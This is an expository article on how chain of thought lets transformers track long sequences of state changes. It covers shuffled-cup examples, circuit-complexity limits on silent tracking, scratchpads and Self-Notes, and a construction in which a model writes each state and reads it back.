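# Chain of thought as written memory for tracking long sequences of state changes

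## State updates, transformer layers and written reasoning

State tracking is the task of working out the state of the world after applying, in order, all the updates listed in a text, as Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) informally describe it in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. Examples include following a chess game from a list of moves, predicting what a program will print, and remembering who holds which object near the end of a long story.

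Large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting its next fragment, often have to solve such problems. Most of them are transformers, neural networks that pass every fragment of text through the same fixed number of layers, however long the list of updates is. Many models also generate a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer and then uses as input. When tracking state, the model can write down the state after each update and work from the written version, as a person would with pencil and paper.

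### Five cups and six swaps

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row at positions 1 to 5, and cup C hides a ball. A player makes six swaps, each between the cups at two positions.

| Swap | Positions exchanged | Row afterwards | Position of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A B C D E | 3 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E | 1 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | C B E D A | 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | C D E B A | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | D C E B A | 2 |
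| 5 | 4 and 5 | D C E A B | 2 |
| 6 | 2 and 5 | D B E A C | 5 |

The *state* is what the updates change and what a later question is about, here the order of the row. An *update* is one event that changes the current state into the next, here a single swap. The *chain length* n is the number of updates between the first state and the question, here 6. Only three of the swaps moved the ball, but nobody could identify those three without tracking the ball. The order of the swaps also matters. If the player had made the second swap before the first, the ball would have been at position 5 after two swaps instead of position 1.

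Computer scientists describe a process of this sort as a finite automaton. In the definition that Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use, an automaton has a finite set of states Q with an initial state q₀, a finite set of possible inputs Σ, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for every pairing of a state with an input. (It also marks some states as accepting, which matters only for yes-or-no questions.) The automaton takes its inputs σ₁, …, σₙ one at a time:

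$$q_i = \delta(q_{i-1}, \sigma_i)$$

For the cups, Σ contains the ten possible swaps, Q contains the 120 possible orders of the row, and δ exchanges two letters. A longer list of swaps is harder because it requires more updates, each applied to the result of the one before. The amount to remember does not grow with the list, because five letters are enough to record any of the 120 states.

The same task has an algebraic form called the *word problem*. It uses a finite monoid, which is a finite set of elements with an associative multiplication and an identity element. A monoid is a group if every element also has an inverse. A "word" is a sequence of elements, and solving the word problem means multiplying out a word of any length to get a single element. Each swap is an element of the group S5, the 120 permutations of five objects, and multiplying two permutations means carrying out one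 after the other. Because multiplication is associative, one can group the swaps in any way as long as their order stays the same. For example, one can combine swaps 1 to 3 into one rearrangement and swaps 4 to 6 into another, then combine the two, without knowing where any cup is. The whole list in the table is equivalent to two swaps, positions 1 with 4 and 3 with 5.

Word problems vary widely in difficulty. The simplest interesting case is parity, which Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal describe as a world with one light switch. An input of 1 flips the switch and a 0 leaves it alone. There is no need to follow the switch step by step, because counting the 1s in any order shows whether the light has changed.

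Five-object permutations offer no shortcut of that kind because their group, S5, is not solvable, meaning it does not break down into a series of commutative pieces. Order matters for three cups as well, but their group is solvable, and Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, count the three-object problem among the easy ones. The smallest non-solvable group is A5, a subgroup of S5 containing the 60 permutations that an even number of swaps can produce. Both Merrill and colleagues and Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, use A5 in their experiments.

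The shell game matters because many other tracking tasks, including simulating finite automata and evaluating true-or-false formulas, can be converted into tracking five or more objects. Barrington proved this in 1986, and Li and colleagues invoke his result. The same result underlies the argument, conditional on a widely held conjecture, that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve the problem at every chain length by *silent tracking*, using only its internal computation and no intermediate text.

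### From the last layer back to the first

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and assigns each one a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to that token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream.

Each layer adds two things. Its attention block brings in information from elsewhere in the text, by weighting the current position and all earlier ones and adding a mixture of their contents. Its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result. Write $x_i^l$ for the vector at position i after layer l. Leaving out some rescaling, the account in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language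 Models*, comes to this:

$$m_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^l = m_i^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l(m_i^l)$$

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally for a particular input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from that distribution.

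As the superscripts show, layer l can use only the output of layer l − 1, at the current position or an earlier one. Suppose a model works out the row after swap 3 at its tenth layer. Later positions can use that result only from the eleventh layer upwards. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, conclude that if each state depends on the one before, each new state must be computed at a deeper layer than the last, and the model eventually runs out of layers. Combining neighbouring swaps in groups lets the same layers handle more swaps, but still only a limited number.

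Generating a token gets round this. Suppose the last layer yields the letter C, the first letter of the row after swap 1. The model appends C to the text. On the next pass C enters at the bottom of the network like any other input token, with every layer still above it. A result that had reached the top of the stack is now available to the first layer. Merrill and Sabharwal write f for the function that takes a text to its next token, and define k steps of generation by

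$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x) \cdot f(f^k(x))$$

where the dot joins the new token to the text. On their account the model can use an intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state". The loop that an automaton has by definition, and that a transformer's layers lack, runs through the text.

Zhang and colleagues set up their word problems in this form. The text gives all the inputs, a separator, and the states so far, $m_1 \dots m_n \,|\, q_1 \dots q_{i-1}$, and the model has to produce $q_i$. For the cups, the text would be the six swaps, a bar, and then the rows of the table in order.

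However, a token can carry much less information than the residual stream. A token is one item from a fixed list, while the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. This hardly matters for the cups, because five letters spell out the whole state. It matters more when the state is a spread of probabilities over many possible situations. Mozer and colleagues also object to making a model write out inferences that people make without noticing, such as which sense of "bank" a story intends. They consider this a "cop out" and would prefer architectures with built-in recurrence.

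### The scratchpad

The idea of writing out intermediate states predates most of this theory. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Show Your Work* under the name "scratchpad". Language models at the time could often write a correct program and then fail to predict its output. Nye and colleagues attributed this partly to the model having to do everything in one pass, with the same number of layers for easy and hard problems. Without changing the architecture, they trained models to write the intermediate steps as text before the answer.

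For long addition, the scratchpad contained the digits and carries of the school method. Models trained on numbers of up to eight digits were then tested on numbers of nine and ten digits. They failed completely on these longer sums without a scratchpad, but larger models did better when they used one. For Python programs, the text alternated between the line of code just executed and the resulting values of all the local variables, much as the table of cups records the state after each swap.

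Written traces had mixed results on programs. On simple synthetic programs, a fine-tuned model with 137 billion parameters predicted the output correctly 41.5% of the time with a trace and 20% without. On programs written by people, with only 374 training tasks, using a trace lowered the share of tasks solved from about 10% to about 5%. Training on many more example traces raised that share to 26.6%, but this score covers only the 212 of 500 test tasks whose traces fit into 512 generated tokens.

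A model trained on worked steps gets more information in training, and this alone might explain its advantage. To test this on addition, Nye and colleagues report an appendix experiment in which they took models trained with the scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training brought no significant benefit. This suggests that, at least for addition, the scratchpad helps because its text is present when the model answers.

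### Storing a result and computing one

Nye and colleagues give two easily confused reasons why writing out intermediate steps would help. The model can keep processing for as long as the problem needs, and it can store intermediate states in the text and attend to them later instead of holding everything in its activations. Their experiments provide both benefits at once, since each line of a trace takes computation to produce and then remains available.

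Later writing has tended to describe chain of thought as storage. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, describes models as using their intermediate steps "as external memory" and cites work on the internals of transformers in support. The phrase is apt because the written row after swap 3 stores the result of some work, so the model doesn't have to repeat it. It is also misleading, because the list of swaps is already in the prompt and the row adds no information that the model lacked.

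A stored result can also go out of date. "The ball is at position 1" is correct after swaps 1, 2 and 3, but wrong after swap 4. A model that keeps the note but can't compute anything further will be right only if nothing relevant has happened since. A model could also reason afresh before each answer and then discard the text, which would give it computation without lasting storage. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, vary storage and computation separately in agents whose surroundings keep changing.

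Extra text adds depth only when it carries results from the last layer back to the first. A row of dots gives the model more positions at which to compute, but if the dots are the same whatever the last layer produces, they carry no results back. For a long chain of dependent updates, the useful computation is the kind whose results the model writes into the text.

### Correct steps and used steps

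A model may write all six rows of the table correctly and still not use them to get its answer. The literature discusses this as a question of "faithful" reasoning, a term that has caused a fair amount of confusion. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) separate two of its meanings in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, using a small example in arithmetic modulo 97. The prompt is 2 × 9 − 19, the written step is 18 − 19, and the answer is 96, which is −1 modulo 97.

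In the first sense, reasoning is faithful if the written step and the answer both match the true ones, and we can check this by comparing texts. Testing for the second sense requires an intervention, such as changing the written step to 20 − 19 and letting the model continue. A model that works from the step will then answer 1, but one that goes straight from the prompt to the answer, which Wang and colleagues call skip-step reasoning, will still answer 96. On the unaltered problem the two models produce identical text, so checking the steps can't tell them apart.

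Other papers define faithfulness differently. *LIFT* (2025) calls a reasoning trace faithful if the answer causally depends on it, even if its steps are false, and measures this by how far the log-probability of the answer falls when someone alters a step. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) requires the process to be both "procedurally correct" and "causally coupled to the final answer". The same model could therefore count as faithful under one definition and unfaithful under the other.

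A *correct step* is a written state that matches the true state at that point. A *used step* is one that the model's later output depends on, as shown by changing the step. In the cups example, suppose we change the row after swap 5 from D C E A B to C D E A B. A model that uses this incorrect row will apply swap 6 to it, get C B E A D, and wrongly report the ball at position 1, while a model that ignores the row will report the correct position, 5.

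Models can also fail to use a written state without any tampering. Mozer and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which Google's Gemini 3 Thinking had to pick a secret number and say whether guesses were too high or too low. It chose 42 in its reasoning text, but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

Editing the text can show whether a model uses what it wrote, but not what state information its activations hold. Researchers mostly use two methods to study that. One is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some quantity from a model's activations, such as the ball's position from the residual stream just after swap 4. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain the information, but, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, this does not show that the model uses it.

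*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The experimenter saves activations from a run on one input, inserts them into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" are inserted into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, the inserted activations relate to which landmark is named. Li and colleagues apply the method to lists of permutations. They change only the first permutation, which changes the final arrangement, and then look for activations from the original run that restore the original answer when inserted into the new run.

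## Why a fixed number of layers limits silent tracking

The case against silent tracking comes from circuit complexity, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the size and depth of the circuits that solve them. The argument goes like this:

1. Any problem that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve in one pass belongs to TC0, the class of problems that threshold circuits of constant depth can solve.
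2. Tracking five cups is at least as hard as every problem in NC1, the class for circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates have two inputs.
3. TC0 and NC1 are different classes.
4. Therefore no such transformer can silently track five cups through lists of every length.

Researchers have proved the claims about transformers and about cups. The conclusion also depends on the standard but unproven conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

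### Transformers as shallow circuits

A circuit in this sense is a network of logic gates without loops. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is roughly how long the circuit would take to run if all its gates could work in parallel. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists use a family with one circuit for every input length n, and they let the number of gates grow as a polynomial in n. In TC0, the depth must stay the same for every n, but a gate may take any number of inputs. Some are majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can, for example, multiply and sort long lists of numbers.

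*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how a circuit can imitate a transformer. The construction replaces each operation inside a layer, such as computing attention weights or applying the MLP, with a small constant-depth circuit. Averaging n numbers is the operation that requires majority gates. Joining these circuits gives a circuit for one layer, and stacking the layer circuits gives one for the whole model. Since the number of layers doesn't depend on n, neither does the depth of the circuit. The construction works for any weights, so better training cannot get a model past the bound.

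The bound depends on precision, the number of bits in each number the model computes. The usual assumption is that precision grows like the logarithm of n, which is enough for a model to number its positions and average evenly over all of them. This is generous, because real models use the same number format at every length. With a constant number of bits, Kolaitis and Sengupta report, a transformer falls into the smaller class AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates. Unlimited precision could take it out of TC0, but no physical computer has that. The theorem is about encoders, in which every token can attend to the whole text. Models that generate text let each token attend only to what came before, which makes them weaker until they start writing intermediate tokens.

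### Barrington's theorem

Barrington's theorem shows that following five shuffled cups is as hard as evaluating an arbitrary logical formula. The version in *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) states that the word problem of every fixed non-solvable group is complete for NC1. This means that the problem is itself in NC1 and that constant-depth circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it.

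We can build an AND gate out of rearrangements. Let α move the cup at position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let β move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. If we carry out α, then β, then undo α, then undo β, a cup that starts at position 1 goes to 2, back to 1, then to 5, and ends at 3. The overall effect is another cycle through all five positions, from 1 to 3 to 2 to 5 to 4 and back to 1.

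Suppose the player performs α and its reversal only if statement A is true, and β and its reversal only if statement B is true. If A is false, the player performs at most β and its reversal, which cancel out. The same happens with α if B is false. The cups end up in a different order only when both statements are true, so the final row shows whether "A and B" is true. Adding one fixed rearrangement at the end negates a statement, and AND and NOT are enough to express any logical formula.

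Gates can also feed into one another, because the combined effect is again a five-cycle and renaming the positions turns it into the α or β that the next gate needs. Each AND gate uses the lists for A and B twice, once forwards and once in reverse, so each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long. A formula of depth d therefore becomes a list of at most $4^d$ rearrangements. When d is $\log_2 n$, this is $n^2$, which is polynomial in n. A constant-depth circuit that could follow five cups through long lists could therefore evaluate any circuit of logarithmic depth, and TC0 would contain all of NC1.

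One might hope for a model that is right on most lists and wrong only on a few nasty ones. Permutations leave little room for that. Take a list g₁, g₂, g₃ and random permutations r₁, r₂, r₃. Replace the list with g₁r₁, r₁⁻¹g₂r₂, r₂⁻¹g₃r₃, and undo r₃ at the end. The new list looks entirely random but leads to the same answer. A model that got 90% of random lists right at every length could then solve any particular list by a majority vote over several such disguises, and constant-depth circuits can do the disguising and the voting. (Strictly, ruling this out takes a slightly stronger conjecture, in which the circuits for different lengths need not follow a common rule.)

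### Whether TC0 differs from NC1

*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, listed the question as open when its status was last checked on 10 August 2026. That could have changed since, because in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems in mathematics, as Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Fortnow's index of the release, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none of the 40 titles concerns TC0 and NC1.

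In November Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

Papers from November still treat TC0 ≠ NC1 as unproven. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) calls it a standard conjecture. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) gives a chain of classes from TC0 through logarithmic space and upwards, with every step "conjectured strict and none proved". NC1 lies between TC0 and logarithmic space, so a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would also prove that the lowest step of that chain is strict.

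Known lower bounds are too weak to prove that TC0 ≠ NC1. A threshold circuit of depth d needs at least $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires to compute parity, where c is about 2.41. At depth 5 that is roughly $n^{1.012}$, barely more than one wire per input. *TC0 wires* also describes a 2019 theorem by Chen and Tell under which a modest-looking improvement would prove TC0 ≠ NC1. A bound of the same form would only have to hold for some NC1-complete problem, with c allowed to be any number above 1. A proof is probably further off than this suggests, because TC0 circuits can compute functions that appear to be indistinguishable from random ones, and Razborov and Rudich showed that the most common style of lower-bound proof can't work against circuits with that ability.

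Kolaitis and Sengupta note that theorists have not even ruled out the possibility that TC0 contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the argument against silent tracking would fail. They also report that constant-depth transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors may grow with the input, so if the two classes were equal, a wide enough silent model could follow the cups at any length.

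### Why the light switch and three cups escape

Barrington's construction needs a step that can be repeated indefinitely. Interleaving α and β with their reversals gives another five-cycle, which the next gate can use. In a commutative group, the same sequence returns everything to where it started. With three cups, the step works once. It can produce a rotation of all three cups, but rotations commute with one another, so a second round changes nothing. Three cups therefore can't encode deeply nested formulas this way, and the same limit applies to every solvable group.

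Three cups can also be tracked by counting. Every rearrangement of three cups is a rotation by zero, one or two places, possibly combined with a flip that reverses the row. After a flip, later rotations count in the opposite direction. A model can therefore work out whether the number of flips so far is odd or even at every point in the list, then add up the rotations modulo 3, giving each a plus or minus sign accordingly. This takes two counts, one after the other, however long the list is, while the light switch takes only one.

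*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) generalises this. Its proof concerns transformers with logarithmic precision and an idealised attention that averages evenly over the best-matching positions. With eight layers, such a model can count modulo any given prime, and stacking such blocks solves the word problem for any solvable group. If TC0 ≠ NC1, these models cannot solve it for any other group.

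A trained model may still not count properly. An attention layer that spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 switch settings computes the fraction that are 1s, which is 0.500 if there are 500 and 0.501 if there are 501. The model must give opposite answers for these two inputs, and the difference between the fractions is ten times smaller for a list ten times longer. With a fixed number of bits, the model can't distinguish them once the list is long enough. Under one standard account of fixed-precision arithmetic, ordinary softmax attention can solve only the lowest of the four levels in the *Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, where a program may set each variable only once.

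Trained transformers do even worse than this theory allows. In the same work, transformers trained directly on tracking problems failed to generalise to longer lists at that lowest level, even though a correct fixed-precision solution exists there. At the level that includes five-object permutations, they did not learn the task even at the lengths in their training data.

### 1,024 updates in ten rounds

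If the conjecture holds, no model with a fixed number of layers can track hard groups at every sequence length. But this limit does not determine the length at which any particular model fails, and the depth a model needs grows very slowly with sequence length.

The reason is that successive updates can be combined into one. Combining 1,024 swaps in neighbouring pairs leaves 512 rearrangements, and combining those in pairs leaves 256. After ten rounds, a single rearrangement is left, equivalent to the whole list, and applying it to the starting row gives the answer. A million swaps take 20 rounds. A fixed number of layers can carry out each round by looking up the result of combining two rearrangements in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Combining three at a time would need fewer rounds but a table of more than 1.7 million entries.

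A transformer can do this at every position at once. In the first round, each position fetches the update just before it, so the position of swap 8 holds the combined effect of swaps 7 and 8. In the second round, that position fetches the result from two places back and holds the combined effect of swaps 5 to 8. In the third, it fetches the result from four places back and holds the combined effect of all eight. Mozer and colleagues explain the depth problem by describing each update as pushing the state one layer deeper. That description applies to a model that works strictly one step at a time, and they acknowledge that composing updates gets around this.

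Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) worked out this theory for finite automata in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, where a "shortcut" is a solution with far fewer layers than updates. They showed that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for any automaton. If the automaton is solvable and has |Q| states, on the order of |Q|² log |Q| layers are enough for inputs of any length.

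They then tested whether training finds such solutions, using 19 automata, inputs of length 100 and models with 1 to 16 layers. For every automaton, including the ones based on A5 and S5, some model got above 99% on new inputs like those in training. So a silent transformer can track five objects at length 100, which needs only seven rounds of pairing. But accuracy dropped when the inputs were longer than in training or had a different proportion of 1s, so the models trained on the light switch had not learned to count in general.

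Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) ask what happens if depth may grow with the input, in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. They prove that repeating a block of layers a logarithmic number of times lets a transformer recognise every regular language, the formal name for the yes-or-no problems that finite automata solve. Mozer and colleagues object that this proof is about which solutions exist and not about which ones training can find. The objection is fair to the proof but not to the whole paper, which also trains models of different sizes on the A5 word problem and measures the longest list n that each can handle. The depth d needed was close to

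$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

Doubling the length of the list therefore required about five more layers. Adding width helped much less, since doubling it let the model track only about seven more updates. These fits come from small models on fairly short lists and may not hold beyond that range, but they match the logarithmic growth that the theory predicts.

The conjecture about TC0 and NC1, by contrast, implies only that depth must grow without bound as the sequence gets longer. It is consistent with a model of ordinary size silently tracking thousands of updates. When a real model fails after 20 updates, the circuit argument probably doesn't explain the failure, and what the model learned in training is a more likely cause.

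### What silent transformers learn

Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models, some of them already pretrained on ordinary text, to read lists of 100 permutations of three or five objects and give the resulting arrangement without writing intermediate steps. They then examined the models' internal workings to find out which method they use.

Before examining the activations, they worked out what patterns different algorithms would produce. If a model follows the list one permutation at a time, the influence of the first permutation should travel a fixed distance along the list with each layer. If it composes permutations in pairs, the total distance travelled should double with each layer. In a patching experiment, they restored the original activations at each layer over a longer and longer opening stretch of the list until the original answer came back. The stretch they needed grew exponentially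 with depth, as expected if the model composes in pairs.

The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms. Some relied on pairwise composition alone. Others first computed the arrangement's parity (whether an odd or even number of swaps would produce it), then used composition to find the exact arrangement. Probes helped distinguish the two mechanisms because, in models that used parity, they could decode it from the activations before they could decode the full arrangement.

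Parity is a sensible thing to compute first because a model can get it by counting, and it halves the number of possible rows, from 120 to 60 for five cups and from six to three for three cups. For five cups, parity is all that a model can get by counting, because what remains is A5, which is not solvable. Parity alone is of little use, since a model that knew only the parity of five cups would guess the row correctly one time in 60.

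Models that relied on composition alone tended to learn faster and generalise better. Li and colleagues could also steer a model towards either mechanism by first training it on a task that encouraged or discouraged using parity.

In the table of cups, each row comes from the one above it. Neither mechanism works this way. In pairwise composition, the row after swap 4 appears in the activations at swap 4, but the model computes it by combining swaps 1 and 2 with swaps 3 and 4, without using the row after swap 3. A model that writes its states does something simpler. It applies one swap to the last row it wrote, and this construction removes the depth limit.

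### State-space models share the limit

Transformers have no loop from one position to the next, so an obvious remedy is an architecture that does. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba keep a vector h that they update at every token:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

This looks just like an automaton, with the vector in the role of the row of cups. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal called their paper *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* because the resemblance is misleading. Writing the recurrence out in full gives

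$$h_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_n A_{n-1} \cdots A_{i+1} B_i x_i$$

so the difficulty lies in the products of the matrices A. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, which makes each product a power of one matrix. Mamba chooses a matrix for each input but keeps it diagonal, which reduces each product to ordinary multiplication of numbers, where order makes no difference. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product. These models therefore belong to TC0 along with transformers, and if TC0 ≠ NC1 they can't follow five cups through lists of every length either. The matrices that represent swaps of five cups are not diagonal, and the order in which one multiplies them matters.

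To test this, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal used three groups of 60 elements each: one commutative, one solvable but not commutative, and A5. They measured how many layers a model needed to exceed 90% accuracy at each list length. On A5, transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the lists grew. A conventional recurrent network did not, and neither did a version of S4 modified so that its full matrix could depend on the input.

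The obstacle is therefore the restricted form of the matrices, not recurrence itself. Partly for this reason, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, chose a different recurrent layer for their language model. They used a version of Gated DeltaNet whose update can swap two entries, and recurrent models of that kind escape the limit.

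## How writing each state removes the limit

An ordinary transformer has no recurrent layer, but it can get the same effect by writing each state down and reading it back. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this works for every finite automaton. For each automaton, they construct one transformer with a fixed number of layers that reads a list of n updates and then decides, in n + 1 generated steps, whether the automaton accepts the list. The proof does not depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. That conjecture is needed only to show that transformers can't do the same for every automaton without writing intermediate steps.

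### One pass for each update

The text begins with a marker at position 0, and the updates σ₁ to σₙ fill positions 1 to n. The model then writes the states q₀, q₁, …, qₙ, one token each, and ends with a token for yes or no. (The n + 1 covers one step for each update and one for the verdict. A count that includes the starting state q₀ comes to n + 2.)

Each new state takes one pass through the network. To write $q_k$, the model does the following:

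1. It reads $q_{k-1}$, the token it has just written.
2. It works out k by counting the states written so far.
3. It uses attention to fetch the update σₖ from position k.
4. It looks up $\delta(q_{k-1}, \sigma_k)$ in an MLP block and writes the result.

The last state is the input token of the current pass, so the model has to find only the right update back in the list.

Attention computes averages rather than totals, so the model has to count indirectly. One attention head spreads its weight evenly over the start marker and the states written before the current one. It reads a 1 from the marker and a 0 from every other token. When the model is about to write $q_k$, the head is averaging over k tokens, so the result is 1/k. The model computes each update's position in the same way. The update at position j has j tokens before it, counting the marker, so the average is 1/j. The model therefore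 needs no position labels in its input, although the proof also works with them.

The lookup is simpler. An MLP block can do it with one hidden unit for each pair of a state and an update, which switches on only when both are present. Five cups have 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so this takes 120 × 10 = 1,200 units.

None of this takes more layers when the list gets longer, because each pass applies only one update.

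### The layer-norm hash

To fetch σₖ, the model needs an attention score that is highest where 1/j equals 1/k. Attention computes a query vector for the current position, and key and value vectors for each position it can attend to. A position's score is the inner product of the query with that position's key, and positions with higher scores contribute more of their values. If the query and key were just the numbers 1/k and 1/j, their product would be largest when j is 1, so the model would fetch the first swap every time.

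Merrill and Sabharwal get round this by turning each number into a direction. They use layer normalisation, a standard operation in transformers that subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by its length. Their layer-norm hash is

$$\phi(x, y) = \mathrm{layer\_norm}(x, y, -x, -y) = \frac{(x, y, -x, -y)}{\sqrt{2x^2 + 2y^2}}$$

The negative copies make the mean zero, so only the division has any effect. Write $\phi_q$ for φ(q, 1). The score for two numbers q and k is then

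$$\phi_q \cdot \phi_k = \frac{qk + 1}{\sqrt{(q^2 + 1)(k^2 + 1)}}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors (q, 1) and (k, 1). It equals 1 when q = k and is smaller otherwise. The automaton construction hashes 1/k and 1/j, but the score is the same as if it hashed k and j.

Suppose the model is about to apply the fourth swap. For swap 5 the score is (4 × 5 + 1)/√(17 × 26) = 21/21.024, or 0.9989. The full set is:

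| Swap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for query 4 | 0.8575 | 0.9762 | 0.9971 | 1 | 0.9989 | 0.9968 |

Swap 4 has the highest score, but only by about 0.001. The written states can't interfere because the construction gives them a key of zero, so their scores are zero too.

The hash also depends only on the ratio of its two inputs. For example, φ(0.3, 0.1) and φ(3, 1) are both about (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22). Averages taken at different positions have different denominators, and this property lets the model compare the counts behind them. The model needs this property to simulate Turing machines but not automata.

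### Running the construction on the cups

If the question is whether the ball ends at position 5, the accepting states are the 24 rows with C in last place. After the six swaps, the model writes the starting row and continues as follows.

| Row just written | Count | Attention retrieves | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 1/1 | swap 1 (positions 1 and 3) | C B A D E |
| C B A D E | 1/2 | swap 2 (positions 3 and 5) | C B E D A |
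| C B E D A | 1/3 | swap 3 (positions 2 and 4) | C D E B A |
| C D E B A | 1/4 | swap 4 (positions 1 and 2) | D C E B A |
| D C E B A | 1/5 | swap 5 (positions 4 and 5) | D C E A B |
| D C E A B | 1/6 | swap 6 (positions 2 and 5) | D B E A C |
| D B E A C | | nothing further | yes |

Attention never retrieves the contents of an old row. The latest row contains everything the model needs to know about the past, and the model uses earlier rows only to keep count. Once the row for swap 2 is written, someone could change the row for swap 1 to a different arrangement and the construction would still give the right answer.

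"Memory" is a slightly odd word for the written text here, because the model in this proof uses each note immediately after writing it and looks back at the instructions rather than at earlier notes. A person with pencil and paper might look back over those notes too.

### Writing states among the updates

Much of this machinery exists because the states come after all the updates. If the model could write each row directly after its swap, the last row would be one token back when the model read a new swap. A head that always looks one token back could fetch that row without counting or using a hash.

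*Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes* (Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that can stop reading the input at any point, write a note, and continue with the note in its context. The paper compared three fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One answered directly, another wrote a scratchpad after reading the whole input, and the third wrote Self-Notes while reading.

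Lanchantin and colleagues' closest task to the cups is a list of program statements such as "x++", some of them conditional, followed by a question about a variable's final value. With Self-Notes, the model writes the new value whenever a variable changes. With a scratchpad, it writes the same values, but it first has to copy out the original statements and find the right place for each value among them. Lanchantin and colleagues call this an additional "alignment" complexity.

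| Task | Test length | Direct answer | Scratchpad | Self-Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program variables | 2–100 statements | 44.6% | 72.2% | 95.5% |
| Program variables | 101–200 statements | 24.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% |
| True-or-false variables | 9–19 statements | 71.3% | 73.7% | 75.2% |
| Naming a chess piece | over 80 moves | 82.9% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Predicting a chess move | over 80 moves | 39.8% | 29.9% | 41.8% |

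Much of the gap on program variables arose because GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens, and the scratchpad, with its copied statements, often exceeded that limit before reaching an answer. The gap is therefore weaker evidence for interleaving than its size suggests. On the true-or-false task, where everything fit within the limit, Self-Notes led by 1.5 points, with a spread of about two points between training runs. On naming chess pieces, the two formats were level. Llama 2, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters, scored 40.3% on the program task when prompted to use Self-Notes and 37.4% when prompted to use ordinary chain of thought.

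A scratchpad doesn't have to copy the updates. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction writes only the states, which saves space but requires the model to match positions by counting. Interleaving avoids both the copying and the counting, but the model has to write its notes before it has seen the question. This is harmless for five cups, since the full row is enough to answer any question about them. In a long story, the model would have to guess which facts will matter or write down all of them.

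### When the state is too large for one token

A single token can represent the order of five cups in a row because there are only 120 possible orders. Twenty cups have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, too many for any vocabulary to give each its own token. The model could instead write all twenty letters after every swap, or only what changed.

After swap 6 in the example, such a note would record that position 2 now holds B and position 5 now holds C. To write it, the model needs the previous contents of both positions. Position 2 last changed at swap 4, when it received C, and position 5 last changed at swap 5, when it received B. Both values are in earlier notes but not in the list of swaps, which gives only the positions exchanged at each step.

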